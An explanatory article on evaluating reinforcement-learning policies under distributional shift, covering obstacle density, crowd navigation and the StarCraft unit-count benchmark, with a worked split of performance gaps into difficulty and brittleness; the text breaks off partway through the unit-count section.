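# Testing reinforcement-learning policies under distributional shift: obstacle density, unit counts and partner behaviour

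## What is tested when a trained policy is moved to changed conditions?

In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself so that later actions earn more. The result is a policy, a rule that maps an agent's observations to actions and is now usually a neural network. In a shift test, the experimenter freezes the trained policy's weights (the numbers that training adjusted) and runs the policy in a deliberately changed version of its environment. For example, a robot that learned to cross a sparsely furnished room gets a crowded one, a policy that learned to command five units in a battle game gets eight, or an agent that learned to cook with one teammate gets another. The experimenter then compares the policy's score with its score under training conditions.

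Much of the field long evaluated policies in exactly the environment they were trained in. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kirk, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) traces the objection to this practice back to Whiteson and colleagues, who warned in 2011 of overfitting to the evaluation. It also cites later studies in which policies did badly on slightly adjusted levels and often failed when only the random starting seed changed.

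*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) includes a small test of distributional shift. Its environments are grids of at most ten by ten cells, in which the agent moves one cell at a time, loses 1 point per step, earns 50 for reaching the goal and has at most 100 steps. In the distributional shift environment, the shortest path in training runs alongside a field of lava. For the test, the lava moves into the next row and covers that path, as DeepMind's blog post *Specifying AI safety problems* explains. The agent should then take a slightly longer route, although it has never met this situation. A2C and Rainbow, two leading learning algorithms of the time, both did poorly.

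Leike and colleagues class this as a robustness problem, which means that the reward the agent sees is also the measure the designers care about, so a badly written reward cannot explain the failure. Because there is only one training layout, a network that reads the lava's position off the grid can earn the same return in training as one that has memorised a sequence of moves. Testing them on a changed layout is the only way to tell them apart.

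### A grid, a robot and a score

Suppose, for example, that a robot has to cross a grid to reach a goal cell. It earns 100 points for arriving, loses 1 point per step, and loses another 10 if it hits an obstacle, which also ends the run. These numbers are invented to keep the arithmetic easy. Each run is called an episode, and its total reward is the return. Before each episode, a generator chooses how many obstacle cells to place and scatters them across the grid, discarding any layout without a free route to the goal.

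That number of obstacles is an environment parameter, c, which is set before the episode starts. Kirk and colleagues call this the "context". In their formalism, the context can affect the starting state, how the state changes, what the agent observes and the rewards it receives, but it cannot change during an episode.

The expected return of a policy π at parameter c is

J(π, c) = E[ r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … ]

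where r₁, r₂ and so on are the rewards at successive steps, E is the average over everything random (the layout, the environment, the policy's own choices), and γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. The robot example sets γ to 1, so every point counts in full.

Training rarely uses one value of c. It draws values from a training distribution, p_train, and averaging J over fresh draws from that distribution gives the in-distribution score:

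J_train(π) = average of J(π, c) over c drawn from p_train

The shifted score is J(π, c′) for a value c′ chosen by the experimenter, or an average over several such values. The gap is the difference:

gap = J_train(π) − J(π, c′)

Kirk and colleagues define a "generalisation gap" in nearly the same way, except that their first term uses the exact settings on which the policy trained. In Procgen, a suite of arcade games with computer-generated levels, the standard protocol is to train on 200 fixed levels and test on the full range of levels from the same generator. The gap then measures how much the policy relied on those 200 levels, not what happens when the number of obstacles increases.

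### Fresh episodes, interpolation and extrapolation

Papers use "generalisation" for at least three different tests. The mildest runs the policy on fresh episodes from the training distribution, with new layouts made by the same generator at the same settings. Kirk and colleagues think this should be the standard way to evaluate any reinforcement-learning policy, but they also say that holding out a few levels and training on all the rest tests for little beyond memorisation.

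An interpolation test uses a parameter value that training skipped but that lies between values it included. An extrapolation test uses a value outside the training range. If a robot trained with 0 to 8 obstacles and with 12 to 20, a test with 10 is interpolation and a test with 30 is extrapolation.

A test can look hard and still be in-distribution. *Learning Curricula in Open-Ended Worlds* (2023) describes agents on a seven-by-seven grid, where touching lava ended the episode with no reward and a random generator placed between 0 and 20 lava tiles during training. The tests included an empty grid, one with 10 lava tiles and one with 20. The work correctly labels all three as in-distribution, even the one with lava on 20 of its 49 cells, because the training generator could have produced them.

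With two parameters there is an intermediate case, which Kirk and colleagues call combinatorial interpolation. In their simulated example, training varies either friction between 0.5 and 1 with gravity fixed at 1, or gravity over the same range with friction fixed at 1. A test with both at 0.5 combines values that occurred only separately in training. A robot that has trained in crowded rooms with its old partner, and with a new partner only in empty rooms, would face this kind of test in a crowded room with the new partner.

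Whether a parameter has an order also matters. Kirk and colleagues expect interpolation along an ordered parameter to be easiest, extrapolation along an ordered parameter to be harder, and extrapolation along an unordered one to be hardest of all. They see no reason to expect standard methods to get entirely unseen values right. Obstacle density and unit count are ordered. Partners are not, unless the experimenter first ranks them by something like skill or speed, and so an unfamiliar partner usually has no "between" to fall into. (That last step applies the survey's reasoning to a case it leaves out, because it covers only single-agent work.)

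### Zero-shot testing and adaptation

A strict shift test is zero-shot, meaning the policy gets no further training in the new setting. Other tests let the policy learn from the changed conditions and measure how fast and how far it recovers. A policy can do badly on one kind of test and well on the other.

Freezing a policy's weights does not fully determine what an experiment tests, because a network with memory can still change its behaviour during an episode. Kirk and colleagues still call this zero-shot if the change happens within the single episode being scored. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) counts it as adaptation whenever a policy uses experience from after the shift to learn task-specific behaviour, whether or not the weights change. One of the methods it classifies, RL², was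 trained on five-by-five mazes and tested on nine-by-nine ones, with a memory that carried over between episodes in the same maze. Under Kirk and colleagues' definition, its score in the first episode is zero-shot but its scores in later episodes are not, although the weights are identical.

"Zero-shot" is also used more loosely for language models with no training on the task. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) tested four language models from 2025 on text versions of the 2017 gridworlds. The distributional-shift environment was the hardest of the robustness problems, with average scores from −54.67 to −6.54, where roughly 40 is attainable. In one failed episode, GPT-5-mini moved up from directly beneath a lava tile after wrongly concluding that it was lined up with the safe gap. These runs involved no training on the original layout, and the prompts omitted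 the goal and the rewards, so there is no in-distribution score for comparison. A low score could therefore come from the change of layout or from trouble reading grids.

### Splitting the gap

Even with both scores in hand, the gap mixes two things. More obstacles make the task harder for everyone, including a policy that trained among them. To separate this from a weakness of the policy itself, the experimenter needs a third number, the score of a reference policy trained directly in the shifted setting. Write it J(π_ref, c′). Adding and subtracting it leaves the gap unchanged and splits it in two:

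gap = [ J_train(π) − J(π_ref, c′) ] + [ J(π_ref, c′) − J(π, c′) ]

The left bracket is the difficulty part. The right bracket is brittleness, the part of the fall that the reference policy does not share.

Suppose the robot always arrives under training conditions and needs 5 steps on average, for an in-distribution score of 95. The experimenter then adds obstacles until the direct route is usually blocked. A reference policy trained in the crowded grid needs 15 steps and scores 85. The frozen policy finds the 15-step detour in three episodes out of four. In the fourth, it follows its old route and hits an obstacle on step 5, for a return of −5 − 10 = −15. Its average is 0.75 × 85 + 0.25 × (−15) = 60, which is 35 below its in-distribution score. Of that gap, 95 − 85 = 10 is due to difficulty and 85 − 60 = 25 to brittleness. If the reference policy had scored only 62, the split would have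 been 33 and 2, and the gap would mainly reflect the difficulty of the crowded grid.

(An average of 60 also conceals that a quarter of the runs end in a crash. *Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (2019), which used five-by-five grids with one lava cell and one goal, for that reason counted solved grids and lava deaths separately, and treated running out of time as an acceptable failure.)

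The difficulty part of the gap can be negative. Suppose all obstacles are removed from the grid. A reference policy then needs 3 steps and scores 97, while the frozen policy keeps swerving around obstacles that are no longer there and still scores 95. The gap is zero, made up of −2 for difficulty and 2 for brittleness. Kirk and colleagues point out that a gap of zero need not mean perfect generalisation, since the test settings may be easier than the training ones.

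They also observe that a policy acting at random is likely to show a gap of zero. Splitting that gap can be misleading. If a policy scores 0 in both settings, against a reference of 85, its difficulty is −85 and its brittleness is 85, even though the policy never worked under either set of conditions. Brittleness indicates that a policy failed because the conditions changed only if the policy had a good in-distribution score.

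In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, Jin, Krasowski and Vanneaux (2025) used gridworlds adapted from the 2017 suite. They trained an agent on one layout with Dyna-Q, an algorithm that learns a table of action values and a simple model of the environment. When they put obstacles across the agent's learned path, it followed the old path and collided. An agent retrained in the new layout found the optimal route, so the layout was solvable and the first agent collided because its policy was brittle.

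However, the three scores show where performance was lost but not why, and they reveal little about learning. The agent observed only its own coordinates. It could not detect a new obstacle before hitting it, and any policy with the same input and training would have failed in the same way.

Another of their experiments shows how a weak reference policy affects the calculation. A gate that was open in training stayed shut until the third time step of the test. The retrained agent took a longer route of 13 steps, while a method that replanned as it moved took 9. Across several starting cells, the retrained agent took on average about 1.35 times the optimal number of steps. A reference policy shows what one training procedure achieved in the shifted setting, which may fall short of what is possible. When it does, the split counts part of the brittleness as difficulty. Obtaining a reliable reference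 policy is therefore a separate design problem.

### Where the change enters

"More obstacles" and "a different partner" are everyday descriptions. Wibowo and colleagues offer a more exact one. They take a single step of interaction and write the joint probability of everything in it as a product of five factors:

p(s, o, a, s′, r) = p(s) · p(o | s) · p(a | s, o) · p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′)

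The formula lists events from left to right in the order they occur. The world is in a state s, the agent receives an observation o of that state and takes an action a, the world moves to a next state s′, and a reward r follows. The formula assumes that the next state depends only on the current state and the action, and that the observation does not separately affect the reward. Each factor has its own generating mechanism, and this taxonomy defines a distributional shift as a change in at least one of the five.

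| Component | Factor | A change of this kind in the robot example |
|---|---|---|
| Initial state | p(s) at reset | Obstacles start in other cells, or in greater number |
| Observation | p(o \| s) | The camera points a little to the left |
| Policy implementation | p(a \| s, o) | The same network runs at lower numerical precision |
| Transition dynamics | p(s′ \| s, a) | Obstacles that used to stand still now move |
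| Reward | p(r \| s, a, s′) | A collision costs 1 point instead of 10 |

The initial state is set once per episode, at reset, while the other four factors operate at every step. Wibowo and colleagues also classify changes by whether they happen between training and evaluation, during ongoing interaction, or both. The shift tests described here belong to the first kind. For the other two, Wibowo and colleagues propose an adaptation score and change each component in turn in a gridworld.

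This scheme is useful because it defines a shift by a change in the underlying mechanism, not by how the data look. Obstacles that move one cell per step under a fixed rule give the agent a different picture every time, but this is not a shift. Changing the rule so that they move randomly, or two cells at a time, would be one. If a policy wanders into unfamiliar areas because the layout has changed, the wandering is a consequence of the shift rather than a further shift.

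Wibowo and colleagues treat any layout fixed at reset as part of the initial state, so a higher obstacle density is an initial-state shift. By the same rule, adding pedestrians changes the initial state. If the pedestrians also walk differently because they have to avoid one another, the dynamics change as well.

The partner takes one more line of algebra. Let b be the partner's action, and let T describe the physics of the world, which takes both actions into account. What one agent experiences as "the dynamics" is then an average over whatever the partner might do:

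p(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π_partner(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

Replacing the partner changes the left side of the equation, even though T stays the same. For one agent, a new partner is equivalent to an environment that responds differently to the same action. Kirk and colleagues note this equivalence when they exclude multi-agent work. If we instead describe both agents jointly, with (a, b) as a single combined action, the change is in how actions are chosen. Wibowo and colleagues accept that the classification depends on the viewpoint.

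The number of units fits the taxonomy worst, for reasons inferred here from the definitions. The taxonomy compares factors before and after a change, such as whether the same action in the same state gives a different result. If each unit contributes two coordinates and a health value, five units make a state of fifteen numbers and eight units make a state of twenty-four. No eight-unit state existed in training with five units, so there is no "same state" to compare. When one policy commands every unit, the list of possible actions also grows, but the formalism of Kirk and colleagues assumes a fixed set of actions.

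The number of units can change without changing the size of the policy's input. A designer can define the state with empty slots for absent units, which makes the count part of the initial state, or give the agent an image, whose size stays the same however many units it shows. Wibowo and colleagues classify one image-based study in which the number of enemies in the first-person shooter ViZDoom changes along with the lighting, textures and map. They place all these changes together under initial state and dynamics. The designer has to choose a representation before the test can run, and two teams that choose differently will have tested different shifts under the same description, "more units".

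## What happens when obstacles or pedestrians are denser than in training?

An experimenter can raise density in steps until the policy fails, which is called a severity sweep. Crowd navigation, in which a robot has to reach a goal among walking people, is well suited to such sweeps, but the crowds tested have usually been thin. *Don't Freeze, Don't Crash* (Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal, 2026) lists ten earlier learned methods, six of which had their hardest test at one pedestrian per ten square metres.

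Their own simulated arena measures 3 m by 3 m. It holds 11 to 16 pedestrians in training and up to 21 in the tests, or 2.33 per square metre. The robot, the pedestrians and the goals start in random places, and the robot has 100 steps to arrive. The main score is safe success, the percentage of episodes in which the robot reaches its goal without touching anyone. Each figure in the table averages five seeds of 100 episodes, and the columns for 17 or more pedestrians show results at higher densities than in training.

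| Safe success (%) with | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSS-Social (their method) | 96.2 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 86.4 |
| LSTM-RL | 91.2 | 92.8 | 85.8 | 83.6 | 80.8 | 74.8 |
| DS-RNN | 43.6 | 38.4 | 36.2 | 28.2 | 22.0 | 12.0 |
| SARL | 47.0 | 39.2 | 34.0 | 28.0 | 16.6 | 9.8 |
| ORCA (not trained) | 95.2 | 93.8 | 92.8 | 87.8 | 83.6 | 74.8 |

PSS-Social loses about 10 points between the lightest and the densest crowd. The robot still reaches its goal in more than 98% of episodes at every density, so almost all of the loss comes from collisions on the way. DS-RNN and SARL, which are older designs, both fail more than half the time even under training conditions, with 11 pedestrians, so little can be learned about the effect of density from their scores at 21. The margin of more than 60 points over learned alternatives reported in the paper's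 abstract holds only against these two. PSS-Social's lead is 11.6 points over LSTM-RL, a network with memory that receives the same information about nearby pedestrians.

ORCA (optimal reciprocal collision avoidance) is a hand-written planner. At each step it works out which velocities would lead to a collision, assuming that everyone else also gives way, and picks one that would not. It is not trained, so it cannot face a shift from training conditions, and it receives the exact position and velocity of every pedestrian. Its safe success still falls from 95.2% to 74.8%, so part of the learned policies' decline must come from the crowd being harder to cross.

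It is hard to tell how much of the gap arises because denser crowds are harder to navigate and how much because the policies weren't trained on them. Zhang and colleagues describe ORCA as an upper bound on what reactive planning can achieve here, but PSS-Social beats it by 11.6 points at 21 pedestrians. They also trained no policy with 21 pedestrians, so there is no reference for separating the two effects.

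### How an empty input slot can break a policy

Their most useful experiment concerns how the network's input represents the crowd. The input has a fixed size, with one slot for each possible pedestrian. Each slot holds four numbers, two for the pedestrian's position relative to the robot and two for the relative velocity. Pedestrians fill the slots in order from nearest to farthest, and unused slots contain a constant that stands for "far away".

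PSS-Social also has a cap on the number of slots it fills. Pedestrians beyond the cap get no slot of their own, however large the crowd. Zhang and colleagues tested the encoding with and without the cap, and with and without sorting by distance:

| Safe success (%) with | 11 | 13 | 15 | 17 | 19 | 21 pedestrians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap, sorted | 96.2 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 86.4 |
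| No cap, sorted | 96.2 | 95.4 | 94.8 | 25.4 | 5.6 | 2.0 |
| Cap, unsorted | 39.0 | 32.0 | 27.0 | 24.4 | 19.2 | 14.8 |
| No cap, unsorted | 39.0 | 32.0 | 27.0 | 7.0 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

With up to 15 pedestrians, the reported results are identical with and without the cap, including the standard deviations. At 17 pedestrians, one more than the training maximum, safe success drops to 25.4% (plus or minus 20.8) without the cap, compared with 94.0% with it.

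The exact match suggests that the cap, which the paper does not give, is 16, the largest number of pedestrians in training. The two encodings would then be identical for every crowd of up to 16, so the same seeds would produce the same policies. The two sorted rows would show those policies with two ways of filling slot 17 and beyond. Other values fit the table badly. With a lower cap, the encodings would have differed during training, and so would the resulting policies. With a cap of 17 or more, the scores at 17 pedestrians would also be identical.

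The collapse comes from a routine piece of preprocessing. Networks learn more easily when their inputs have similar scales, so training code often keeps a running mean μ and a running variance σ² for each input and rescales each new value x:

x̂ = (x − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The code then usually clips the result to a fixed range. VecNormalize, a widely used tool of this kind, is the example that Zhang and colleagues name.

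Without the cap, slot 17 holds the same padding constant at every training step, because training never includes a seventeenth pedestrian. The slot's running mean settles on that constant and its running variance falls to nearly zero. The rescaled input is 0 throughout training, which does no harm.

In the test, a seventeenth pedestrian appears and the slot receives a real value for the first time. If that value exceeds the padding constant by 1 and ε is 10⁻⁸, the rescaled input is 1/√(10⁻⁸) = 10,000. In a slot with a standard deviation of 0.5, the same difference would give 2. Clipping to ±10, for instance, makes the input smaller, but the network still receives 10 in a slot that was always 0 in training.

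The weights on that input make the problem worse. A weight that multiplies an input of 0 gets no gradient, so training leaves it at its random starting value unless the optimiser also shrinks all weights. The network therefore multiplies a huge input by a random weight and adds the result to the output of its trained weights. This follows from how gradient descent works. Zhang and colleagues attribute the collapse to padded inputs that become active and destabilise the normalised input. Four such inputs become active with 17 pedestrians, and twenty with 21. If the five seeds are separate training runs, random weights would also explain the large spread at 17 pedestrians, because some policies would happen to have small weights on these inputs and others large ones.

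This is an unusually clear case of brittleness. Both sorted rows face equally dense crowds, probably with the same weights, so difficulty cannot explain the 84.4-point gap between them at 21 pedestrians. Even without a reference policy, the capped version shows that 86.4% is attainable. The average at 11, 13 and 15 pedestrians is 95.5%, so difficulty explains at most about 9 points of the uncapped version's fall. The policy was able to avoid people in a dense crowd, but the preprocessing gave it meaningless input.

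The capped encoding still depends partly on density, although the paper calls it "density-invariant", because it includes several summary numbers about the whole crowd. One of these is the number of pedestrians divided by a constant. If training crowds are uniformly distributed from 11 to 16 pedestrians, their mean size is 13.5 and the standard deviation is 1.71. A crowd of 21 then puts this input (21 − 13.5)/1.71 = 4.4 standard deviations above its mean, unless the value is clipped. That is unusual but far less than 10,000, and the network has at least learned weights for this input.

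Without sorting, a given slot may hold a pedestrian about to hit the robot or one on the far side of the arena. Safe success is then only 39.0% with 11 pedestrians, even before any shift, so these policies had failed to learn the task.

The method also adds a reward during training that penalises closeness to pedestrians and encourages progress towards the goal. The closeness penalty is scaled down as more people surround the robot, so that it does not outweigh everything else in a crowd. At 21 pedestrians, policies with the good encoding but no additional reward reach 79.6%. Adding the reward without the scaling gives 80.4%, and adding both gives 86.4%. The standard deviations are 6.7, 7.4 and 2.5, so this gain of about 7 points is much less certain than the effect of the cap. At 15 pedestrians and below, the three versions differ by less than 3 points, so testing only at those densities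 would have given no reason to prefer any of them.

Zhang and colleagues also use the gap between PSS-Social and LSTM-RL to measure the reward's contribution, but the two also differ in their networks. The plain network without the additional reward beats LSTM-RL by 4.8 points at 21 pedestrians, so a good part of the 11.6-point gap does not come from the reward.

### Diluted attention and frozen robots

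Some networks avoid padded slots by using attention, which scores each pedestrian, turns the scores into weights that sum to 1, and takes a weighted average. This works for a crowd of any size, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it creates another problem, which they call dilution, where a dangerous pedestrian counts for less in the average as the number of bystanders grows. If a pedestrian who is about to hit the robot gets a score of 3 and everyone else gets 0, the usual softmax formula gives that pedestrian a weight of e³/(e³ + 10) = 0.67 in a crowd of 11 and e³/(e³ + 20) = 0.50 in a crowd of 21.

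Attention dilution is a plausible hypothesis for why SARL and DS-RNN decline, but the study reports no attention weights, and both policies already performed poorly within the training range. A network could learn to give dangerous pedestrians much higher scores, which would make dilution negligible. If a dangerous pedestrian scored 10 instead of 3, that pedestrian's weight would stay above 0.99 in both crowds.

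Hand-written planners have a different weakness. As people close in, fewer velocities are free of collisions, and eventually there may be none. The robot then stops and waits, which is known as the "freezing robot problem". Zhang and colleagues count a robot as frozen whenever its speed drops below a threshold. PSS-Social is frozen less than 1% of the time, while ORCA freezes more as the crowd grows.

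Planners differ in how often they time out and how often they hit someone. *A New Trajectory-Oriented Approach to Enhancing Comprehensive Crowd Navigation Performance* (Zhou, Piao and colleagues, 2025) reports that the social force model, which treats pedestrians as sources of repulsion, succeeded in only 14.4% of episodes with 20 pedestrians, timing out in 69.1% and colliding in 16.5%. ORCA timed out in 3.8% but collided in 21.8%. The simulated pedestrians ignore the robot, so ORCA's assumption that others will give way is false.

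### Training in dense crowds and testing in sparse ones

Zhou and colleagues also tested a policy trained in the denser setting, which the 21-pedestrian tests did not include. Their sparse setting has 5 pedestrians placed at random along a circle with a 4 m radius, and their dense setting has 20 on a circle with a 6 m radius. They trained a policy in each setting and tested both policies in both settings. They did this twice, once with a standard reward and once with an extra penalty for abrupt changes in the curvature of the robot's path.

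| Success (%) | Trained with 5 | Trained with 20 | ORCA (not trained) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tested with 5, standard reward | 92.9 | 96.3 | 95.7 |
| Tested with 5, smoothness penalty | 97.0 | 97.6 | 95.7 |
| Tested with 20, standard reward | 68.0 | 87.0 | 74.4 |
| Tested with 20, smoothness penalty | 70.5 | 90.2 | 74.4 |

With the standard reward, the sparse-trained policy falls from 92.9% to 68.0% in the dense setting. If the dense-trained policy, which scores 87.0% there, is the reference, difficulty accounts for 92.9 − 87.0 = 5.9 points of the drop and brittleness for 87.0 − 68.0 = 19.0. With the smoothness penalty, difficulty accounts for 6.8 points and brittleness for 19.7, so most of the drop is due to brittleness under both rewards.

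ORCA's performance falls by 21.3 points between the same two settings, over three times the estimate of added difficulty based on the reference policy. ORCA is an untrained planner with its own weaknesses in crowds, so its fall shows how much harder the task became for ORCA, not for a learned policy. Its 20-point fall in the 3 m arena is no better as an estimate of how much harder that task became for a learned policy.

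In the other direction, policies trained with 20 pedestrians and tested with 5 do slightly better than those trained with 5, by 3.4 points with the standard reward and 0.6 with the smoothness penalty. Brittleness is therefore negative, which is possible only because the reference policy is not the best available. Zhou and colleagues report that training in the sparse setting was unstable with the standard reward, so the reference policy there was probably weak.

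The asymmetry probably arises because a robot in a dense crowd also encounters sparse conditions. A robot training among 20 people sometimes has only one or two nearby, so it practises dealing with them too. A robot training among 5 is seldom surrounded, so it rarely has to find a way out.

Training in a crowd can still change behaviour in ways that a success rate does not show. With the smoothness penalty, the dense-trained policy was faster in the sparse setting than the sparse-trained one (11.5 seconds on average against 13.9), but its discomfort rate, which counts approaches to within half a metre of a person, was higher (5.7% against 3.0%). With the standard reward, dense training lowered the discomfort rate from 5.6% to 3.9%.

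These results also cover a modest range of densities, because the circle grows as the number of pedestrians quadruples. Density rises from about 0.10 pedestrians per square metre in the sparse setting to 0.18 in the dense one, which is still less than a tenth of the density in the 3 m arena. Each score averages ten sets of 500 scenarios, but the paper does not state how many times each policy was trained, so the small differences in the sparse setting could be luck.

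### Fixed obstacles and a walking robot

Adding pedestrians changes several things at once, because they move and get in each other's way, whereas fixed obstacles are simpler. In *An AI Scientist that Doesn't Drift*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the crowd study, simulated a four-legged robot (the Unitree Go1) crossing a 30 m by 30 m room full of upright cylinders. An existing policy, kept frozen, moves the legs. The policy under test sets the robot's forward, sideways and turning speeds from the goal's direction and distance, 64 laser range readings and its own recent commands. An episode ends when the robot arrives, hits something, falls over or runs out of time.

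The obstacles come from a Poisson process, which scatters points independently at a fixed average density. Training uses 0.04 obstacles per square metre, or 36 in the room on average. The number varies between episodes with a standard deviation of √36 = 6, so most training rooms have between 24 and 48. The tests use densities from 0.01 to 0.16, or averages of 9 to 144 obstacles. The densest tests are effectively extrapolation. A Poisson count has no upper limit, but the probability of a training room with 144 obstacles is below one in 10⁴⁰.

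A short calculation shows what the extra obstacles do. The robot and the cylinders each have a radius of 0.3 m, so a straight run is clear only if no cylinder's centre lies within 0.6 m of the robot's line. For a run of 10 m, that is a strip of about 12 m². The chance that a strip of this size is empty is e^(−12 × density), which is 62% at the training density and 15% at the highest one. A policy that mostly drove straight in training has to turn again and again in the test. (Checking that a route exists at all is a separate matter.)

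Zhang, Zeng and colleagues combine the six success rates into one composite score:

S = (S₀.₀₁ + S₀.₀₂ + S₀.₀₄ + 1.5 S₀.₀₈ + 2 S₀.₁₂ + 2.5 S₀.₁₆) / 9

where each S on the right is the percentage of 100 episodes that succeed at that density. Two thirds of the weight goes to the three densities above the training value. They compared five starting policies, two of which learned by imitation and not by reinforcement:

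| Starting policy | Kind of training | Composite | Range for the three densest settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with privileged critic | Online reinforcement learning | 85.83 | 78.7–85.8 |
| PPO | Online reinforcement learning | 83.0 | 74.5–83.0 |
| Velocity commands | Imitation of a route planner | 78.72 | 68.1–78.7 |
| Waypoints | Imitation of a route planner | 63.39 | 45.1–63.4 |
| IQL | Reinforcement learning from recorded data | 62.98 | 44.5–63.0 |

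PPO (proximal policy optimisation) learns by acting in the simulator. The privileged critic is a second network that helps with training and receives a planned route that the policy never gets. IQL (implicit Q-learning) learns only from recordings of the route planner. All the scores except IQL's come from a single seed, so another run could easily change the order of the top two.

The study plots the success rate at each density but does not tabulate the values, so the last column above is inferred from the composite. The lower end of each range assumes that the policy never fails at the three lightest densities, and the upper end assumes that it does no better in dense rooms than in light ones. The figures are averages that use the study's own weights. For the two weakest policies, the success rate in dense rooms could be anywhere from under half to nearly two thirds.

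The composite also mixes ability with resistance to the shift. A policy that scores 100% at the three lightest densities and then 90%, 70% and 50% has a composite of 77.8, the same as a policy that scores 77.8% at every density, even though the first policy's success rate halves as density increases.

In preliminary tests, raising density lowered these policies' performance by tens of points at the densest setting, while changing obstacle shape, obstacle size or room size lowered it by less than ten points each. Zhang, Zeng and colleagues therefore chose to study density. However, the comparison depends on how much each parameter was changed, and a fourfold rise in density is large.

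They then looked for ways to improve the scores, using an automated loop in which language-model agents proposed, ran and analysed experiments. The rules fixed the training density at 0.04, so there is again no policy trained at the densest setting to compare against. The experiments still reveal some causes of failure.

The planner that the imitation policies copied had a sideways velocity of exactly zero in all 8.65 million recorded steps. Turning early is enough to avoid most obstacles in a sparse room, but a policy cannot learn to sidestep by imitating a planner that never does. The team then added a layer to the planner for braking and sidestepping.

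Training the same network on new recordings of this planner, without changing the training density, raised the composite from 78.72 to 90.96, the best result of any trained policy in the study. At least 12 points of the original shortfall therefore came from what the policy had learned to do rather than from overcrowded rooms.

The same kind of recordings badly hurt the waypoint policy, whose composite score fell to 8.06 in a single run. That policy predicts a series of points, and a separate controller steers towards them. The controller cannot move sideways, so demonstrations of braking and sidestepping taught the policy to stop.

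Several other experiments tested ways to make the policy's behaviour less sensitive to density. One penalised the network during training for changing its output when the density of its input changed. This worked as intended, but it also halved the effect of the laser readings on the robot's turning, and the composite fell to 73.96. Another added a training objective for density invariance and scored 75.74, against 87.28 for a matched policy without it. A third gained 2 points, too few to be conclusive. Penalising changes in the output can train a robot to ignore obstacles, whereas the cap in the Zhang, Xu and Aggarwal study kept the scale of the inputs stable and still let the policy react to them.

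The highest score came from adding a filter to a frozen imitation policy, with no further training. The filter checked each command against the laser readings and slowed the robot when it was heading for a collision. This raised the composite score from 87.54 to 92.43. The team picked the best of five filter settings using the test densities, so the gain is probably somewhat overstated.

### The same number of pedestrians, moving differently

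Crowds with the same average density can move differently. In *Towards Generalizable Safety in Crowd Navigation via Conformal Uncertainty Handling*, Yao, Zhang and colleagues (2025) kept 20 pedestrians in a 12 m by 12 m area and changed how they moved. In one test, a fifth of the pedestrians could walk at up to 2 m/s, twice the robot's top speed. In another, all followed the social force model instead of ORCA. In the third, they walked in tight groups.

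| Success (%) | Training conditions | Faster pedestrians | Social force | Groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORCA (not trained) | 67.8 | 60.3 | 92.6 | 49.4 |
| SafeCrowdNav | 89.1 | 69.7 | 91.3 | 75.7 |
| CrowdNav++ | 86.1 | 73.2 | 92.5 | 81.8 |
| Plain reinforcement learning | 92.7 | 74.2 | 95.7 | 71.1 |
| With uncertainty as an input | 94.1 | 77.0 | 97.4 | 83.1 |
| With uncertainty and a constraint | 96.9 | 87.2 | 99.0 | 94.1 |

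The last three rows use the same network structure, and the scores for the learned policies average three training runs. Every method does better when the pedestrians follow the social force model, so an unfamiliar crowd can be easier. Groups are much harder for most of the learned policies, even though the average density is the same. Plain reinforcement learning loses 21.6 points. The full method, trained in the same crowds, still reaches 94.1% with groups, so the task is still feasible. Groups change how many people the robot meets at once, which the average density over the whole area does not measure.

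The full method tries to measure how far its predictions of the pedestrians can be trusted. It predicts where each pedestrian will go and draws a circle around each predicted position. After every step, it compares the prediction with what happened and adjusts the radius δ̂:

δ̂ ← δ̂ − γ(α − err)

Here γ sets the size of the adjustment, α is the error rate the designer will accept, and err is 1 if the pedestrian ended up outside the circle and 0 otherwise. With α = 0.1, each miss increases the radius by 0.9γ and each hit reduces it by 0.1γ, so the changes balance when one prediction in ten misses. If pedestrians move in unfamiliar ways, misses become more common and the circles grow. The actual method, adaptive conformal inference, runs several of these estimators with different values of γ and gives more weight to whichever has been most accurate. The circles therefore adapt to the new crowd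 during the episode without any change to the network's weights.

Giving the network the size of the circles helped only a little against faster pedestrians. It lost 17.1 points, compared with 18.5 for plain reinforcement learning. Also constraining how far the robot could intrude into the circles over a training episode reduced the loss to 9.8 points. With groups, the extra input alone improved the result by 12 points, but the results varied a lot between training runs.

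The full method also makes the robot more cautious. Under training conditions, the robot takes 17.5 seconds on average to reach the goal, compared with 12.9 seconds with plain reinforcement learning, and its path is about 5 m longer.

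## What happens when the number of units changes?

Adding units to a team increases the number of agents that have to coordinate, and adding enemies increases the number of targets each agent can choose from. Much of the evidence on both comes from battles in the strategy game StarCraft II. Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues (2019) turned these battles into a benchmark in *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (SMAC).

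SMAC leaves out the economic side of the game. Each learning agent controls one unit and sees only what is near it, while the game's built-in script controls the enemy. The team wins if it kills every enemy before time runs out, and its score is its win rate. The benchmark has 14 scenarios, such as 5 marines against 6, or 2 giant walking machines against 64 small creatures. Each scenario fixes the number and types of units on each side.

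### Why many networks cannot run with more units

A SMAC agent observes the distance, horizontal offset, vertical offset, health, shield and type of every other unit in sight. It can move in four directions, stop or do nothing, and it has a separate attack action for each enemy. In the benchmark, the total ranges from 7 actions against one enemy to 70 against 64 enemies.

An ordinary network has a fixed number of inputs and outputs. If an agent observes 6 attributes of each other unit, and each attribute takes up one number, then with 3 marines on each side it receives 5 × 6 = 30 numbers about the other units and chooses among 9 actions. With 5 on each side, it receives 9 × 6 = 54 numbers and chooses among 11 actions. A network built for the smaller battle cannot run in the larger one because it has no weights for the extra 24 inputs and no outputs for attacking the fourth and fifth enemies.

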